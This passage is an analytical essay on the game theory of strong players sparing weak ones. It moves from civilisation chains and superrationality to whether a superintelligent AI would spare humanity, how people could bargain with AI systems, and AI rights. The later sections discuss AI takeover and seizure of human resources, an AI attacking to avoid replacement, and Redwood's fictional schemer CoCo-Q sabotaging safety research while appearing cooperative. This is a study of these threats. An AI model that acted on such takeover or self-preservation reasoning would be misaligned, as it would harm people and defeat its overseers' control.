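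Chu's Avengers never face this choice, because they are programmed to retaliate however much they lose by it. In the simulation, a population with enough Avengers can defeat Opportunists, but this doesn't explain why a selfish player would become an Avenger. A nice player who left the fighting to others might get the same protection at less risk, and if everyone reasoned this way, there would be no Avengers left. The survival figures group all nice players together, so they don't show whether Avengers do worse than the nice players they protect.

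Sugden's collections avoid most of this difficulty, because refusing to help a worker in bad standing saves money. In the Dutch diary study, too, people facing a powerful offender tended to keep away or gossip rather than confront the offender. Bystanders are therefore more likely to protect the weak by withdrawing their cooperation than by confronting an offender on a stranger's behalf. Withdrawing cooperation works only against an offender who still wants it.

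## Does the chance of meeting someone stronger give the strong a reason to cooperate?

A player who can take whatever it wants from a weaker one, without fearing the victim or bystanders, may still meet someone who could do the same to it. Several people have argued in online essays that this possibility gives even a selfish player a reason to spare the weak. Their usual example is civilisations in space, which have no common authority to protect them.

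Suppose civilisation B discovers a weaker one, A. If B spares A, both get 2 points. If B exploits A, B gets 3 and A gets nothing. So B gives up 1 point by sparing A, and A gains 2 by being spared. A stronger civilisation, C, may later discover B and face the same choice, then D may discover C, and so on. A civilisation in the middle of the chain gets 3 points in total if everybody exploits and 4 if everybody spares.

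A can never return the favour, so B needs another reason to spare it. The proposed rule is that each civilisation should treat the next weaker one as that one treated those below it. Let p be the chance that B will later meet a stronger civilisation that follows this rule. B gives up 1 point by sparing A and gains 2p points on average, so it should spare A if p is above 1/2. More generally, if B loses c by sparing A and gains b by being spared, p must be above c/b. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in the donation game, with the continuation probability w in place of p.

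Only stronger civilisations that care how B behaved count towards p. A civilisation that spares everybody or exploits everybody gives B no reason to spare A. Exploiting A may also make B stronger, and so less likely to meet a civilisation stronger than itself. Suppose B has a 60% chance of meeting a stronger follower of the rule if it spares A, and a 40% chance if it takes A's resources. B gains 1 point by exploiting A and loses only 0.8 on average, so it will exploit A.

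Universal exploitation is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to spare the weak. If a civilisation has a 90% chance of meeting someone stronger, it should follow the rule of sparing the weak only if more than 56% of stronger civilisations do. Supporters of the rule expect players to learn to reach the better equilibrium, but a civilisation may be the stronger player only once, and it has little chance to see how others fared by choosing differently.

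### Punishing an exploiter

Taken literally, the rule is not an equilibrium after every possible history (what game theorists call subgame perfect), though its supporters also claim that it is. Suppose B has exploited A. Under the rule, C should now exploit B. But D, judging C by the same rule, will see that C exploited somebody and will exploit C. So C gains 1 point by punishing B and loses 2p later. If p is above 1/2, C would rather spare B, and B, foreseeing this, has no reason to spare A. If p is below 1/2, C will punish B, but B won't be deterred. The literal rule is subgame perfect only if p is exactly 1/2.

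Letting C exploit B instead of requiring it doesn't help, because D still holds it against C. The rule has to distinguish exploiting the innocent from exploiting an exploiter, as Sugden's collections for sick workers did with good standing. A civilisation is in good standing if it has never exploited anyone who was in good standing. Under this rule, everyone spares those in good standing and exploits the rest. The table assumes that A has harmed nobody.

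| What B did to A | What C did to B | D's treatment of C under the literal rule | D's treatment of C under good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spared | Spared | Spares | Spares |
| Spared | Exploited | Exploits | Exploits |
| Exploited | Spared | Spares | Spares |
| Exploited | Exploited | Exploits | Spares |

Only the last row is different, but that is enough to make the rule work. C now gains a point by punishing B and loses nothing afterwards, so the threat to B is credible. B then loses 2p by exploiting A, so sparing A is B's best choice whenever p is above 1/2, whatever happened before. This differs from the costly punishment in the laboratory games, which leaves the punisher with fewer points.

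That profit gives a strong civilisation that wants B's resources a motive to find, or invent, some earlier victim of B's. Like Hume's European settlers, it would be judging a case it stood to gain from.

The players must also agree on who counts as a player. People kill animals for food, so a stronger civilisation that counted animals would find people in bad standing, while one that counted only builders of radio telescopes might not. If nobody knows which creatures stronger civilisations will count, a cautious civilisation might be kind to more kinds of creature than it otherwise would. But it gives up something for each of them, and the chance that any particular kindness will matter to someone stronger may be well below c/b.

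### Pensions and other chains

Economists have studied the same structure in the overlapping generations model, where people are first young and then old. The young can support the old, who can't repay them, and must rely on the next generation for support when they grow old themselves. A worker is in B's position, giving up c to support the old and hoping to receive b from the next generation. According to *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Samuelson introduced the model in 1958, and Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, used it to study whether old-age pension schemes can last.

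Selfish workers will pay for pensions if the next generation would refuse to support anyone who hadn't paid. As in the chain of civilisations, this works only if people don't lose their own pensions for refusing to support those who hadn't paid. The main difference is that workers can be almost certain that another generation will follow.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, applies the idea to organisations that outlive their members. People with finite careers cooperate more in such an organisation than they would in a one-off game. It can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, probably because they still have many years of other people's effort to lose, while someone about to retire has none. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves more generally that players with finite lives can sustain approximately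 any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives, and the overlaps between them, are long enough.

Civilisations that deal with each other only once don't have that long overlap. They are closer to pensioners, whose support comes from people they never helped and depends entirely on what those people know about them.

The arrangement can also be partial. Lancia, Russo and Worrall (2024) study how generations should insure each other when the young can default on what earlier generations promised to the old. When complete insurance isn't possible, the best scheme makes transfers depend on past events, even if each generation faces the same circumstances. A civilisation that wouldn't spare a weaker one entirely might similarly leave it part of what it had.

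### How much of the past must they know?

To judge C, D has to know what C did to B. If C exploited B, D must also know whether B deserved it, which depends on what B did to A, and possibly on what A did to another civilisation before that. D can stop looking only when it reaches a civilisation that spared its weaker neighbour or had no weaker neighbour to exploit.

If civilisations can see only a limited number of past encounters, cooperation collapses. Suppose each sees only the two most recent. C knows how B treated A, and how A treated a still weaker civilisation, Z. D knows how C treated B and how B treated A, but nothing about Z. Since D's response can't depend on what happened to Z, C has no reason to take it into account either. The same is true of everyone, so each civilisation will look only at the most recent encounter. But then D's response to C can't depend on how B treated A,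 so C has no reason to consider that when deciding how to treat B. No one's conduct then affects how others treat them, so everybody exploits. The same reasoning applies to a memory of twenty encounters, but takes more steps.

*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* finds that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out transfers between generations if nobody chooses at random. Transfers can continue, even when people know very little, if players who are exactly indifferent between two choices pick at random and let old information affect the odds. But if people's preferences vary slightly at random, these schemes collapse and nobody transfers anything. Yoon (2001), in *An anti-folk theorem in overlapping generations games with limited observability*, likewise finds that for certain classes of games, newcomers who see only the recent past can't sustain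 cooperation.

A trustworthy public label would solve the problem, because D could check C's current standing without reconstructing C's whole history. Joseph Chu's simulation had a label like this for aggressors. Such a label would be harder to arrange among civilisations, since whoever exploited the victim may also control the victim's records.

### Knowing that you are the strongest

A civilisation that knows it is the strongest has no reason to follow the rule. If the second strongest also knows its rank, it expects the strongest to exploit it whatever it does, so it will exploit those weaker than itself. The same reasoning applies to each weaker civilisation in turn, just as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round reason backwards from that round and defect in every earlier one.

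The chain unravels completely only if nearly everyone knows their position. Suppose there are ten civilisations, each meets the one below it, and those that don't know their position think they are equally likely to be in any remaining position. The weakest has nobody to spare, so only the other nine have a choice.

| Civilisations that know their position | Chance, for each of the others, of meeting a stronger follower of the rule |
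|---|---|
| None | 8 in 9 |
| The strongest | 7 in 8 |
| The strongest two | 6 in 7 |
| The strongest five | 3 in 4 |
| The strongest seven | 1 in 2 |
| The strongest eight | 0 |

With the original payoffs, civilisations that don't know their position still have a reason to spare the weak as long as no more than six of the nine know theirs. If the strongest civilisation is certain of its position, that is bad for its immediate neighbour but hardly changes anyone else's calculation.

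Supporters of the rule argue that no civilisation could be certain of its rank. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and older civilisations may be hidden or too far away to have arrived yet. But even an uncertain civilisation has reason to exploit the weak if it thinks p is below c/b, the ratio of what it loses by sparing them to what it gains by being spared. If that ratio is a half, a long search of an empty sky could be enough to convince it. If the ratio is a thousandth, a chance of just over one in a thousand is a reason to spare the weak. In both cases, p has to be the chance of meeting someone stronger who will find out what happened, cares about it, and wouldn't have spared the civilisation anyway.

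### Cooperating with civilisations you will never meet

A player who expects never to meet anyone stronger might still have a reason to spare the weak if its choice is evidence of what others choose. This reasoning is called superrationality, and Hofstadter proposed it for people who reason alike. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies it to civilisations too far apart to affect each other.

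In his "donation ladder", the participants on a long list all reason in similar ways, and none of them knows their own place on it. Each can either add $5 to the next person's payoff or take $2 for themselves. No one can repay the person before them, so repeating the game wouldn't help. But someone who cooperates has reason to think that the person before them, who faced the same choice, cooperated too. If m is the chance that the two make the same choice, cooperating brings 5m on average and defecting brings 2 + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 70%.

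If participants know their places on the list, the first defects because nobody above could help them. The second works this out and defects too, and so on down the list. Oesterheld notes that everybody would have promised to cooperate before learning their place, and that cooperation survives among players who stick to whatever policy they would have chosen then. Decision theorists call such players "updateless". An updateless player would help the weak even after learning that nobody is stronger, because the earlier policy still applies, but a player who becomes updateless only after learning this doesn't have this reason to help.

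Oesterheld then describes a case very like the chain above. Most civilisations conceal themselves, so none knows which is the strongest. Yours finds a primitive one, with feeble defences and diseases that you could cure in an instant, and your advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. He thinks you have good reason to refuse if your choice is closely enough correlated with those of other civilisations. With the original payoffs, let s be the chance that somebody stronger will face this choice about you. You should then spare the weak if

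2s(2m − 1) > 1.

If s is 90%, m has to be above 78%. If s is 60%, m has to be above 92%, and if s is 50% or less, even perfect correlation isn't enough. So the stronger you think you are, the more like you the other civilisations must be for their likely kindness to give you a reason to be kind. A causal decision theorist won't see any reason here to be kind.

The two arguments also require different things of the players. If a stronger civilisation will judge you by your record, you want that record to be public. The correlation argument doesn't require anyone to see what you did, but Oesterheld stresses that the help must be sincere, because a civilisation that only pretends to help should expect others to pretend too. Both arguments work better if everyone hides how strong they are, because if they all advertised it, the strongest would know that it was the strongest.

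Distant civilisations can also cooperate by promoting each other's goals. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. This person can do 1 unit of good by their own values, or 100 units for people elsewhere who care about art, science or happiness. Somewhere else, a lover of art may live in a world full of art and suffering and face the opposite choice. If they reason alike, each does better by serving the other's goal. A civilisation with no rivals nearby could therefore gain from cooperation, but only if it cares what happens in places it will never see and if others can work out what it values.

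A superrational civilisation can have reason to help civilisations that can't help it in return, provided its choice correlates with the choices of others that can. Oesterheld thinks it can safely exclude only those who don't cooperate superrationally themselves. Any stricter limit, such as leaving out the weak, would make others more likely to leave it out. But this exception still excludes many of the weak. Hume's imaginary creatures, too feeble to resist, would be protected if they reasoned superrationally about distant worlds, but animals, which don't reason this way, wouldn't be.

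Civilisations might work out which general norms beings everywhere would accept, and follow those instead of trading favours. They wouldn't need to simulate each other, since each can reason about what the others would conclude, much as FairBot looks for a proof of what its opponent will do. Respect for boundaries, meaning not entering another's territory, body or mind without consent, seems a good candidate because nearly every being has a boundary of some kind to protect.

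Weak civilisations have the most to gain from a norm that the strong cooperate with the weak. The more powerful a civilisation is, the less it gains, and one that knew it was all-powerful would gain nothing. Uncertainty about rank reduces this difference, and so does the risk that others will punish offenders even at a loss to themselves. But there is no reason to expect these to cancel the difference exactly, so the norms that civilisations converge on may favour the powerful.

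It is also unclear how many strong civilisations would reason this way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if such reasoning maximises expected payoffs by its own standard, its users won't necessarily acquire more resources. The civilisations that become strong might instead be those that take everything within reach.

### Why Soares thinks none of this will save us

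Nate Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues against the hope that an argument of this kind would lead an AI system with goals unlike ours to leave us a share of the universe. Soares accepts that a clever paperclip maximiser would cooperate in some one-off prisoner's dilemmas, but only when cooperating brings it more paperclips. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the maximiser does. People who release a powerful AI when they can't tell how it will treat them, as in his story of a boxed maximiser, are in much the same position as the rock.

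Soares applies this even to an AI that expects to meet other civilisations. He doubts that many of them would object to dealing with an AI that had betrayed its makers, since they too would take advantage of someone who cooperates unconditionally. He also doubts that trade with those who did object would be worth as much to the AI as half of the universe within its reach. Aliens might one day buy copies of human minds that the AI had saved, and give them somewhere to live. Soares calls that relying on the kindness of aliens, and says it wouldn't be a trade between people and the AI.

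His objection is also strong against the chain argument. The AI will spare us to protect its reputation only if enough of the agents it might meet later would exploit it for not sparing us. We have no evidence that they would.

A different way to make the strongest player doubt its position is to suggest that it may be in a simulation, run by someone stronger to see how it behaves. Soares has several replies:

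- An AI could recognise the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run and accounts for the AI's own origin. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and watch how people react, which would be hard to fake without simulating a great many human brains.
- Even if it were in a simulation, it would have no particular reason to think that the simulators reward kindness to people. They might reward it for achieving its own goals, or for making corkscrews.
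- People can't buy half the universe with a smaller part of the same half. Suppose they promise to run copies of the AI in their half and to reward it with 1% of the universe. An AI that shares gets 51%, while one that keeps everything gets 100%.
- Promising to make simulated copies suffer if they don't share is a threat, and an AI that gave in to threats would invite more of them.

Soares also considers a much smaller request, for a single star system, which is about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach. To refuse, the AI would need to be extremely confident that it would gain nothing by granting the request, but he thinks a superintelligence could be that confident. It would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, and could get some of this by studying human brains and seeing that people never looked closely enough to make their choice depend on the AI's.

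### An offer of ten planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that Soares refuted only the weaker versions of the simulation argument. He traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and sets out a version in which people in the worlds where things go well provide the resources.

Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and goes on to settle a large part of the universe. It then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of these, an AI with other goals takes over. If it leaves people alive and free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it always will, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or starts checking whether the world is real before making the change, it gets at most a server to run on.

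An AI that has just taken over can't yet tell whether its world is real or a simulation. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is a simulation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it should spare Earth when the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. As it grows it may become sure that the world is real, but by then it will have committed to sparing Earth. This is the donation ladder with a player who has to commit before learning its position.

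The proposal addresses several of Soares's objections. The simulators are far more advanced than the AI they are testing, so they can build a convincing simulation. They ask for one planet and offer more than one in return, and the reward comes from resources the AI never controlled. Matolcsi also argues that the simulation is not a threat, since it would leave most AI systems no worse off. He thinks simulators would reward kindness to people in particular because people's descendants are among those most likely to simulate this moment in Earth's history. An AI could read his essay and see that some people want to carry out the plan.

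Simulators who reward harming people would weaken the offer. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 15% chance that it is being tested by someone who will give it ten planets for sparing people, and an 8% chance that the tester will give it ten for harming them. Sparing people then brings it 1.5 planets on average. Harming them brings 1.57, with 0.8 from the hostile simulators and 0.77 from keeping Earth in the real world. Simulators who want corkscrews made elsewhere in the universe don't have this effect, because the AI can please them and still leave Earth alone.

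### What the offer would cost

In the comments on his essay, Soares raised the further problem that people may almost never succeed. Let q be the chance that they do, and suppose each successful humanity runs k simulations. There are then qk/(1 − q) simulated takeovers for every real one. Ten planets in each simulation outweigh one real planet if 10k, the total number of planets a successful humanity gives away, is greater than (1 − q)/q.

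| Chance that people succeed | Planets a successful humanity must pay to save one Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 20% | more than 4 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| One in a million | about a million |
| 75 coin tosses all coming up heads | about 4 × 10²² |

Running more simulations with a smaller prize in each makes no difference, because only the total matters. Soares suspects that it is already more or less settled whether people will succeed, even if nobody knows which way, just as someone may be unsure of a law of physics without thinking that it holds for some particles and not others. In his example, shown in the last row, success would take 75 lucky coincidences, and the survivors would hardly have the resources to save a single star for the rest.

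Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and sees no reason to count only histories that branch off from today. More histories lead to success if they can branch off two hundred years ago. The timing of the AI's decision also matters. Someone who doesn't know whether a problem was hard can reasonably assign a 20% chance that it was easy, and an AI in that position would use the second row. It would use the last row only after working out how hard the problem was, and by then it may be too late to bind itself.

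Soares also asked how survivors could know what to offer, since some failed worlds will have produced AIs that want paperclips and others AIs that want giant gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's scheme they don't have to guess, because they give the planets to whatever AI behaved well in the simulation and let it use them for anything except torture.

Survivors may not be willing to give up planets for this deal. Soares thinks they could do more good by using the planets directly. Matolcsi agrees that the deal is bad for someone who only wants as many happy lives as possible, because it gives up several planets to save one. But he expects enough people to care about their friends and their friends' children in the worlds that fail, and says he would make the trade himself. Soares conceded that survivors might secure an asteroid for people in many of the failed worlds if they had to give up little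 enough for it, though he thought the prospect "pretty dicey".

An AI could refuse the request even though it is small. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for us by giving up that fraction. But the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who might like it. A smaller sacrifice lowers the threshold c/b without removing it, so the AI still needs to expect something in return, which Matolcsi's ten planets are meant to provide.

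A broader scheme would test strong players of every kind, including in simulated worlds where the simulators have tampered with the inhabitants' reasoning. Even a player with an apparent proof that it always wins would then have some reason to doubt the proof. But a player who can't trust its own logic would also have little idea whom the simulators want it to spare. They might care about people, octopuses or rocks, and it can't leave everything alone. Testing for one recognisable act, such as leaving people on Earth in peace, would leave the AI with less to guess.

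Even if the offer works, it secures very little. The AI would keep everything beyond Earth, and people might still die in large numbers while it took over. Matolcsi would shrink the reward as more people died, but would still give two planets to an AI that left only some people alive and free. He thinks a better deal is possible with an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, because it has little use for the rest of the universe. Simulators could promise such an AI certain survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, and only a 50% chance of survival if it left Earth alone.

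## How could people bargain with AI systems far more capable than they are?

An AI system that doesn't expect to meet anyone stronger may still share with people if it gains more from an agreement than from acting alone. How much it shares depends on each side's disagreement point, which is what that side gets if bargaining fails. The side with the better disagreement point is stronger because it can more easily refuse a deal.

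### What each side gets without a deal

Suppose people and an AI can produce 10 units by working together. If they don't agree to do so, the AI gets 4 and people get nothing, so an agreement creates 6 extra units. The standard solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, splits the extra units equally if each side values every additional unit as much as the last. The AI gets 4 + 3 = 7 units and people get 3.

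| AI's disagreement point | AI's share | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

As the AI's disagreement point approaches 10, people's share approaches zero. Refusing unfair splits then doesn't help much, because in the last row the AI loses at most 0.2 units if people refuse. People do better if they can lower the AI's disagreement point or offer the AI more. In the third row, they would get 2 units instead of 1 if the AI could get only 6 alone, and 3 if the two sides could produce 14 units together instead of 10.

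If the alternative to a deal is a fight, each side's disagreement point depends on how likely it is to win and how much the fight would destroy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a war between people and AI systems that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from fighting and people can expect 4%. An equal split of the remaining 20% then gives people 14% in total, most of which comes from avoiding the war's damage. If the war would destroy only 1% of resources, people would get about 5%.

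An AI's attitude to risk also affects how much people must offer it to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI values each extra unit of resources as much as the last. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains that such an AI with a 50% chance of taking over will cooperate only if people offer it more than half of the universe's resources. It suggests training AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have. If an AI's satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, for example, it would accept anything above a quarter. But if its chance of taking over were 99%, it would still want 98%, so this training helps much less once an AI is confident of winning.

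### Why a stronger AI might not take everything

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them something. The AI wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson works through four cases, starting with one where people are still strong enough to punish theft.

In that case, the AI chooses between buying the zinc and stealing it. If it steals, people can take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine or a limit on its electricity. The sanction would leave the AI worse off than buying, but people will impose it only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by accepting it. Suppose they lose 5 units by accepting a theft. If they would lose 3 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 6, the threat isn't credible and the AI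 steals. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some thefts, much as societies tolerate some crime.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals that control other territories. People it robs can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI is patient enough, it will take only part of the zinc each round so that they stay. This works only if people would be better off under the rival than staying and being robbed. Thompson assumes they would be, perhaps because the rival needs less zinc. If the rivals work together, people have nowhere better to go.

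The third case is a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. It can still have a reason not to take all they have, because people who have lost everything will produce less. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler taxes subjects instead of robbing them because the ruler has a stake in their future output.

Let S be what the AI gains in the round when it seizes everything, T what it gains each round by taking only a part, and s what it gains each round after a seizure. (These are Thompson's letters and don't refer to the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.) Let δ be the AI's patience, meaning how much it values a gain in the next round compared with the same gain now. Taxing people forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S now plus s in every later round. Taxing is at least as good when

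T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which means δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the AI gains 4 units at once by seizing everything and loses 4 in every later round. It prefers taxing only if its δ is at least 4/8, or 0.5. The calculation is the same as for tit-for-tat, with seizure as the temptation, taxation as the reward for cooperating and the leftovers as the punishment. It also applies to the AI with rivals, if s is what that AI gets after people have fled.

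Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But its patience does very little for people here, who pay the tax every round and get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, though it would have a reason to keep them healthy and productive.

In Thompson's last case, the AI can take things only once, so it has no stake in what people produce later. If people produced a lot of zinc, the AI would take it all, so they produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's study of how people in precolonial west central Africa traded with bandits.

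The AI pays first and receives the zinc later, so it must be patient enough to trade. Suppose the trade is worth E to the AI, ignoring people is worth I, and a gain at delivery is worth β times as much as the same gain now. The AI will pay if βE ≥ I. With E = 5 and I = 3, β must be at least 0.6. If β is lower, the AI leaves people alone at subsistence, since Thompson assumes that what little they have isn't worth stealing. The threat to stop producing works only if the AI can't force people to work.

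### When the AI can do people's work

Thompson concludes that people face full predation only if they can't punish or escape the AI and it is impatient. But the third case also assumes that the AI gets less after a seizure than it would from taxing people. The next table shows what happens as the AI gets better at doing people's work itself, with S still 10 and T still 6.

| What the AI gets each round after a seizure (s) | Lowest patience (δ) at which it taxes instead |
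|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 6 | none below 1 |

Once the AI can run the mines as productively as it needs to, s reaches T, and people are unprotected however patient the AI is, because it gains 4 units by seizing everything and loses nothing afterwards. If people also occupy land or use energy that the AI wants, s may be higher than T, and the AI then loses something every round it leaves them alone.

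An AI that expects to be able to replace people later has a reason to wait before seizing everything, but only for a while. If it will be able to replace them from round 20 and its δ is 0.9, it does best by taxing them for 18 rounds and seizing everything in the nineteenth. People who foresaw this might try to shut it down before then.

The same problem affects payment in advance. If the AI gets as much by ignoring people as by trading with them, it has no reason to pay. It may still leave them alone, but only if it has no use for what they live on.

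Thompson thinks people will remain useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that a less capable worker can be worth hiring if the more capable one has better things to do. Salib and Goldstein rely on the same principle. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She saves $200 by paying Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty is slower.

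Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people could. But if a shortage of computer chips limits its search, using chips to control repair robots would mean finding fewer primes, so it might hire people to do the repairs and pay them with vaccine formulas. This trade could continue however capable the AI became, because there are always more primes to find.

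If energy is the limit instead, people compete with the AI for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage can make hiring people better for the AI than ignoring them, but it doesn't make hiring them better than taking what they need to live. Alice gains by hiring Betty, but she might gain more by taking Betty's house if nobody could stop her.

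### Legal rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein mainly discuss AI systems less powerful than Thompson's, with roughly human abilities, that could either defeat people or lose to them. If each side leaves the other alone, both get 3,000 points. If both attack, they get 1,000 each. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. These are Axelrod's payoffs multiplied by a thousand, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma.

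People can attack an AI by shutting it down or retraining it to have different goals. AI systems are currently property, so a company can do this to its own systems whenever it likes, and the police and courts will support it. The threat of legal punishment won't deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether giving AI systems rights could change their incentives.

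They first consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted, which would still let people make it work for them. Suppose the AI gets 1,500 points by obeying and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to a fight, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But this works only with certain payoffs. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 points instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving it alone, for a total of more than 4,000. People also give something up by respecting the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it.

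Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attacker might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have got by attacking.

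This count gives the last trade the same value as the first. If each side values the next trade at δ times the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value a gain a year from now at 80% or more of the same gain today to prefer trade. With one trade a year, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of trade ending could be enough to make it attack. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how large or frequent trades must be compared with what an attacker could seize.

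Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Let V be the total value of trade and q the chance that the other side will stay peaceful. Attacking brings 5,000 if the other side is peaceful and 1,000 if it isn't, while trading brings V or nothing. Trading is better when

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which means q > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

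If V is 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. If V is 6,000, the threshold falls to 50%, and if V is 14,000, to 10%. Salib and Goldstein think rights could also help create this trust. They would grant AI systems rights early, while people could still force them to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate.

Critics worry that an AI with property could use it to become too powerful to need people. Salib and Goldstein agree that this could happen if the AI starts with moderate power and its rights help it gain so much more that it no longer fears a fight or benefits from trade. They reply that without rights such an AI would attack almost at once, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. But delay does harm if people could have won an early fight and would lose a later one.

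Suppose people would have a 50% chance of winning an early fight with AI systems and no chance of winning a later one. If an early fight is certain unless AI systems have rights, granting them rights is worthwhile as long as the chance of lasting peace is above 50%. But if the chance of an early fight without rights is only 40%, people stay in control 80% of the time, so rights would need to bring a better than 80% chance of lasting peace. Salib and Goldstein's case therefore depends heavily on their claim that conflict is almost certain without rights.

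They would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. An AI might lose its property for buying weapons or for improving its own abilities without human oversight. They also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves or to keep their activities private. People could also make an attack less profitable, for instance by building a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This would worsen the AI's disagreement point while doing less damage to people, who depend less on those chips. Because the system would be automatic, the threat wouldn't depend on people's willingness to carry it out after they had lost.

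### Why growing power undermines promises

A promise that an AI makes while it is weak may be worth nothing once it is strong. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that people could still shut down and that offers them a large share of the universe if they let it become a superintelligence. The supplement advises against accepting, partly because the AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake.

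A deal could fail even if the AI sincerely prefers it to being shut down. Suppose there are two rounds, with 10 units to divide in each. If people shut the AI down now, they lose what it would have produced and get 8 units a round, or 16 in total. If they let it grow, it will be able to take 9 of the 10 units in the second round. Even if it gives them all 10 in the first, they can count on only 11 in total, so they shut it down.

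Both sides would do better if the AI gave people 10 units in the first round and 7 in the second. People would get 17 and the AI would get 3 instead of nothing. But the AI can break its promise and take 9 units in the second round, and nothing it says beforehand changes that. If its power grew more slowly and it could take only 3 units in the second round, people could count on the other 7 and would have no reason to shut it down.

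Political scientists use this reasoning to explain why a country might attack a rising rival. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), described it as a commitment problem, in which the rising side can't bind itself not to use its future strength. Robert Powell later extended the argument by showing that bargaining can break down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side can't compensate the other side in advance. The same reasoning can lead an AI to attack people. An AI that expects its developer to replace it with a new model is losing power, and may prefer to attempt a risky takeover now rather than rely on the developer's promises.

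People could trust such a promise if they could read the AI's code well enough to see that the AI would keep it, as programs read each other's code in the single-game models. Otherwise, they would be safer making deals in which the AI delivers everything important before it becomes stronger.

### Deals while people are stronger

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes bargaining with AI systems before they can take over. A schemer is an AI that works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. The paper calls a schemer "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, by itself or through a successor that shares its goals.

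In Redwood's fictional example, a company in 2028 uses a model called CoCo-Q to automate its software engineering. CoCo-Q would like to take over but knows that it can't, so it does most of its work properly but secretly sabotages safety research. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over. A deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. CoCo-Q could have revealed that it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers didn't want, and told them about its sabotage and the security flaws it had found.

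CoCo-Q may have no better option than dealing with people, who can discuss terms with it now. It could instead help CoCo-R in the hope of a reward, but it can't negotiate with a model that doesn't exist yet, and CoCo-R might have quite different goals.

Suppose CoCo-Q has a 1% chance of eventually getting everything it wants, and its help would raise the chance that people stay in control from 70% to 80%. People could offer it a share of future resources, which they could hand over only if they stay in control. The table shows how large the share must be if the AI is risk-neutral and doubts that they will keep their promise.

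| AI's confidence that people will pay if they can | Smallest share it would accept | People's expected share if they do pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | just over 1.25% | 79% |
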